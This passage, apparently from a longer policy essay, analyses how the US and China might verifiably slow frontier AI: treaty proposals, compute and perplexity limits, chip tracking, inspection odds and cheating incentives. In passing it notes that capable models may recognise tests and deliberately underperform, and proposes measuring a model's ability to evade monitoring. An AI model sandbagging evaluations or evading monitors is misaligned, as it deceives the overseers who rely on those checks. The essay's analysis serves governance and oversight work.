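The strictest proposals are treaties. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By common estimates, training GPT-4 in the early 2020s took about twenty times the proposed limit. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. People could keep using existing models that are safe. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

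In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think states are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities.

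Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law for the domestic part of the plan, including a "speed limit", a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

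Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

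| Proposal | What it restricts | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | The coalition's inspectors and national intelligence services | Action by other members |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence | A bid for dominance, as rivals judge it | Each state's intelligence services | Sabotage |
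| Amodei's law | How soon a stronger model may help build its successor | Evaluators inside the companies | The government can block risky training |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Ability relative to people | Not specified | Not specified |

### What to count

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. A few companies design and make almost all the advanced ones, so their sales records could provide an initial count. But a count wouldn't show how the chips are used, since the same chip can be switched within hours from training a prohibited model to running a permitted customer service.

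Compute, the total number of operations in a training run, is closer to what matters. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. A thousand of them would reach the draft treaty's limit in 29 days, while sixteen would need about five years, so smaller clusters can safely go unregistered. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed halved every year, in three years a legal run could produce a model that today would take eight times the limit. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to police than chips.

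Tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a network or helping design a pathogen, measure the danger most directly. But they come after the developer has built the model, and a capable model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing developers by a simpler number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average (strictly, the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the pretraining loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company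 stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison with GPT-4o, which has roughly the same loss as o3 but scores only 127.

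Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. A limit on pre-training would also push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

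Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but his objections hold regardless. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues, who belong to a forecasting group, think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how a company divides its computing power.

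These measures could work among companies that open their records to the same evaluators. Two rival governments would do better to start with chips and compute, because claims about them can be checked against physical evidence. The ABM Treaty's rule on radars had the same advantage.

### How to check

Satellites can find the largest data centres by their cooling equipment and their power supply, which may be large enough for a city. But satellites would be little help in enforcing the draft treaty's limit, because a thousand H100s need only roughly 1.5 megawatts with cooling and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

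Chip records would have to fill that gap. Each chip could have a registered owner and location, which inspectors could check in person. One American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to confirm where advanced chips are after export. Amodei supports it and two other chip bills, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but the same technology could help to verify a treaty if China trusted it, which seems unlikely at present. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied.

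*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check how the chips in a registered data centre have been used. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner gives inspectors a record of its training runs, and they rerun small parts to see whether the results match the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If the owner had cheated on 1% of its chips, a sample of 29 would have about a 25% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. Sampling cannot detect chips held at an undeclared site.

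Evaluators working inside AI companies could notice what automated monitoring misses. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. METR's assessment shows both the value and the limits of such access. Anthropic let METR share its broad conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and this right would be worth including in any treaty. Still, if an American company restricts an evaluator it invited in this much, a Chinese inspector would see far less. The two governments would probably have to rely on chip logs and power records, without access to each other's models.

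Staff might also report a secret project. In July 2026, according to Constantin, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a call for action, which suggests that some would speak up if the law protected them. Inspectors could not count on such reports from a secret Chinese laboratory or an American military one, where telling a foreign inspector could be treason.

### When cheating pays

Checks do not have to be perfect. A government has reason to keep a limit when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the gain from cheating:

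*d* × *L* > *G*

Suppose secretly training a stronger model would bring a gain of 10. If the other side found out, it would impose sanctions and start racing openly, for a loss of 40. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

A fast, decisive lead increases the gain from cheating. If the lead is worth 60, no inspection can deter a country from seeking it, because the loss from being caught is only 40. A decisive lead may also let the country ignore sanctions, which would reduce that loss. And a faster project gives inspectors less time. The table below assumes that inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project in any month, and that the loss remains 40.

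| Length of the secret project | Chance of detection before it ends | Largest gain the limit can withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 92% | 37 |
| 12 months | 72% | 29 |
| 6 months | 47% | 19 |
| 3 months | 27% | 11 |
| 2 months | 19% | 8 |

With a gain of 10, the limit holds if the project takes three months and fails if it takes two. Recursive self-improvement could shorten projects in this way, so inspectors who are good enough today may not be next year.

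The gain from cheating also depends on whether the country that cheats can control the AI it builds. Say a decisive lead is worth 100, losing control of the AI is worth −200, and the country's leaders think they have a 70% chance of keeping control. The expected gain is 70 − 60, or 10, as in the first example. At 90%, it is 90 − 20, or 70, which no inspection can offset. At 60%, it is negative, so the country has no reason to cheat even without inspections. The figures are invented, but they suggest that leaders' beliefs about control may matter more than the quality of the inspections. By the same reasoning, safety research that makes leaders more confident of keeping control also makes cheating more tempting.

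### After a breach

Washington could wait six years for Moscow to give way over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but in a dispute over a three-month AI project, the two sides would need to have agreed on a timetable beforehand. The accused government might have three days to explain and a week to admit inspectors, and would switch off the disputed machines in the meantime. Switching them off is expensive, but it does little lasting harm if the accusation is false.

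If the accused refuses, the other side could cut off chips, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose sabotage as a further step, which would make cheating less worthwhile even without a treaty. But their scheme is closer to pre-emption than to nuclear deterrence, because a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened. The saboteur also has to rely on an estimate of what is going on inside a building. The victim of a cyberattack on a data centre may not know whether a wider attack is coming. A country that expects sabotage also has good reason to bury and disperse its chips, which makes them harder to monitor. Announcing the steps of escalation in advance, as the three authors recommend, would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but neither side would learn from it how close the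 other was to success.

### Why missile defences were easier to give up

Governments owned the missile defences they gave up in 1972, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a market worth $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei also wants governments involved, partly because competition law may stop companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

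Missile interceptors are useful only in an attack, but the chips and models that a treaty would restrict are also used to write software and look for medicines, so limiting them would sacrifice benefits even if there is never a crisis. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, cites such benefits as a reason not to pause. The public may be more willing to accept this loss than the companies are. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

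Satellites could give years of warning of a new missile-defence radar. They can also see a data centre, but it can switch from permitted to forbidden work overnight, and an AI limit that makes sense in 2026 may be out of date by 2027. AI is easier to limit in one respect, because almost all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers, whereas missile defences had no single bottleneck. A treaty could start with those suppliers.

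### Washington, Beijing and the chips

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported both positions but found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The summit was unlikely to produce limits on AI, since American officials had said beforehand that the talks would focus on trade, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

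Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His remark does not fit well with Xi's appeal for human control of AI in Washington that day, which The Business Times reported. Xi had also called for shared rules and technical standards in July. But he can support rules in general without giving anything up, and he has not publicly offered to cap the training of Chinese models.

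Chip controls make agreement harder. On 16 November Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, BigGo Finance reported. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as one of several tests of the two countries' fragile détente. Beijing had already complained that such controls hold back its companies.

A treaty based on chips would ask China to declare its chips to the country that is trying to limit its supply. An honest declaration would show Washington where its export controls are failing. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips and to buy American ones through middlemen, and both kinds are harder to trace. Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the controls. One reason to keep them is that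 chips already delivered would stay in China if Beijing later left the agreement. But if the controls stay, Beijing would have to help verify a treaty while under restrictions meant to keep it behind. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, so the terms of their chip trade could soon change again.

### Would a limit hand the lead to the rival?

If only one country slows down, the other can overtake it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises Amodei's view of China but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

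By contrast, a limit that both countries keep lets China catch up but does not in itself put it ahead. Suppose American models score 100 on some measure and Chinese ones 90, both gain 5 points a year, and the two governments set a ceiling of 110. The Americans reach it after two years and the Chinese after four. China could then take the lead only by cheating or by making better use of equally capable models.

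Many Americans would refuse even that. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a fair defence of a delay of some months, but a much weaker defence of an indefinite ceiling. The other ways of restraining China also include the chip controls that are an obstacle to a treaty.

Bauschard asks what a lead in AI would consist of, how large it would have to be, and how it would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. This creates a difficulty for both camps, because the more a lead matters, the more urgent a treaty becomes, but the harder it is for a country to give up its lead and the greater the temptation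 to break the treaty.

A narrower limit might avoid some of this. Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a joint ban on that would be consistent with Xi's public statements. Both countries could keep improving their models under supervision, so neither would have to give up its AI industry. A government that broke the ban would also be the first to risk losing control of its own system. However, outsiders could not verify compliance by counting chips. They would depend on evaluators and staff inside the laboratories, and neither government has yet offered the other access to them.
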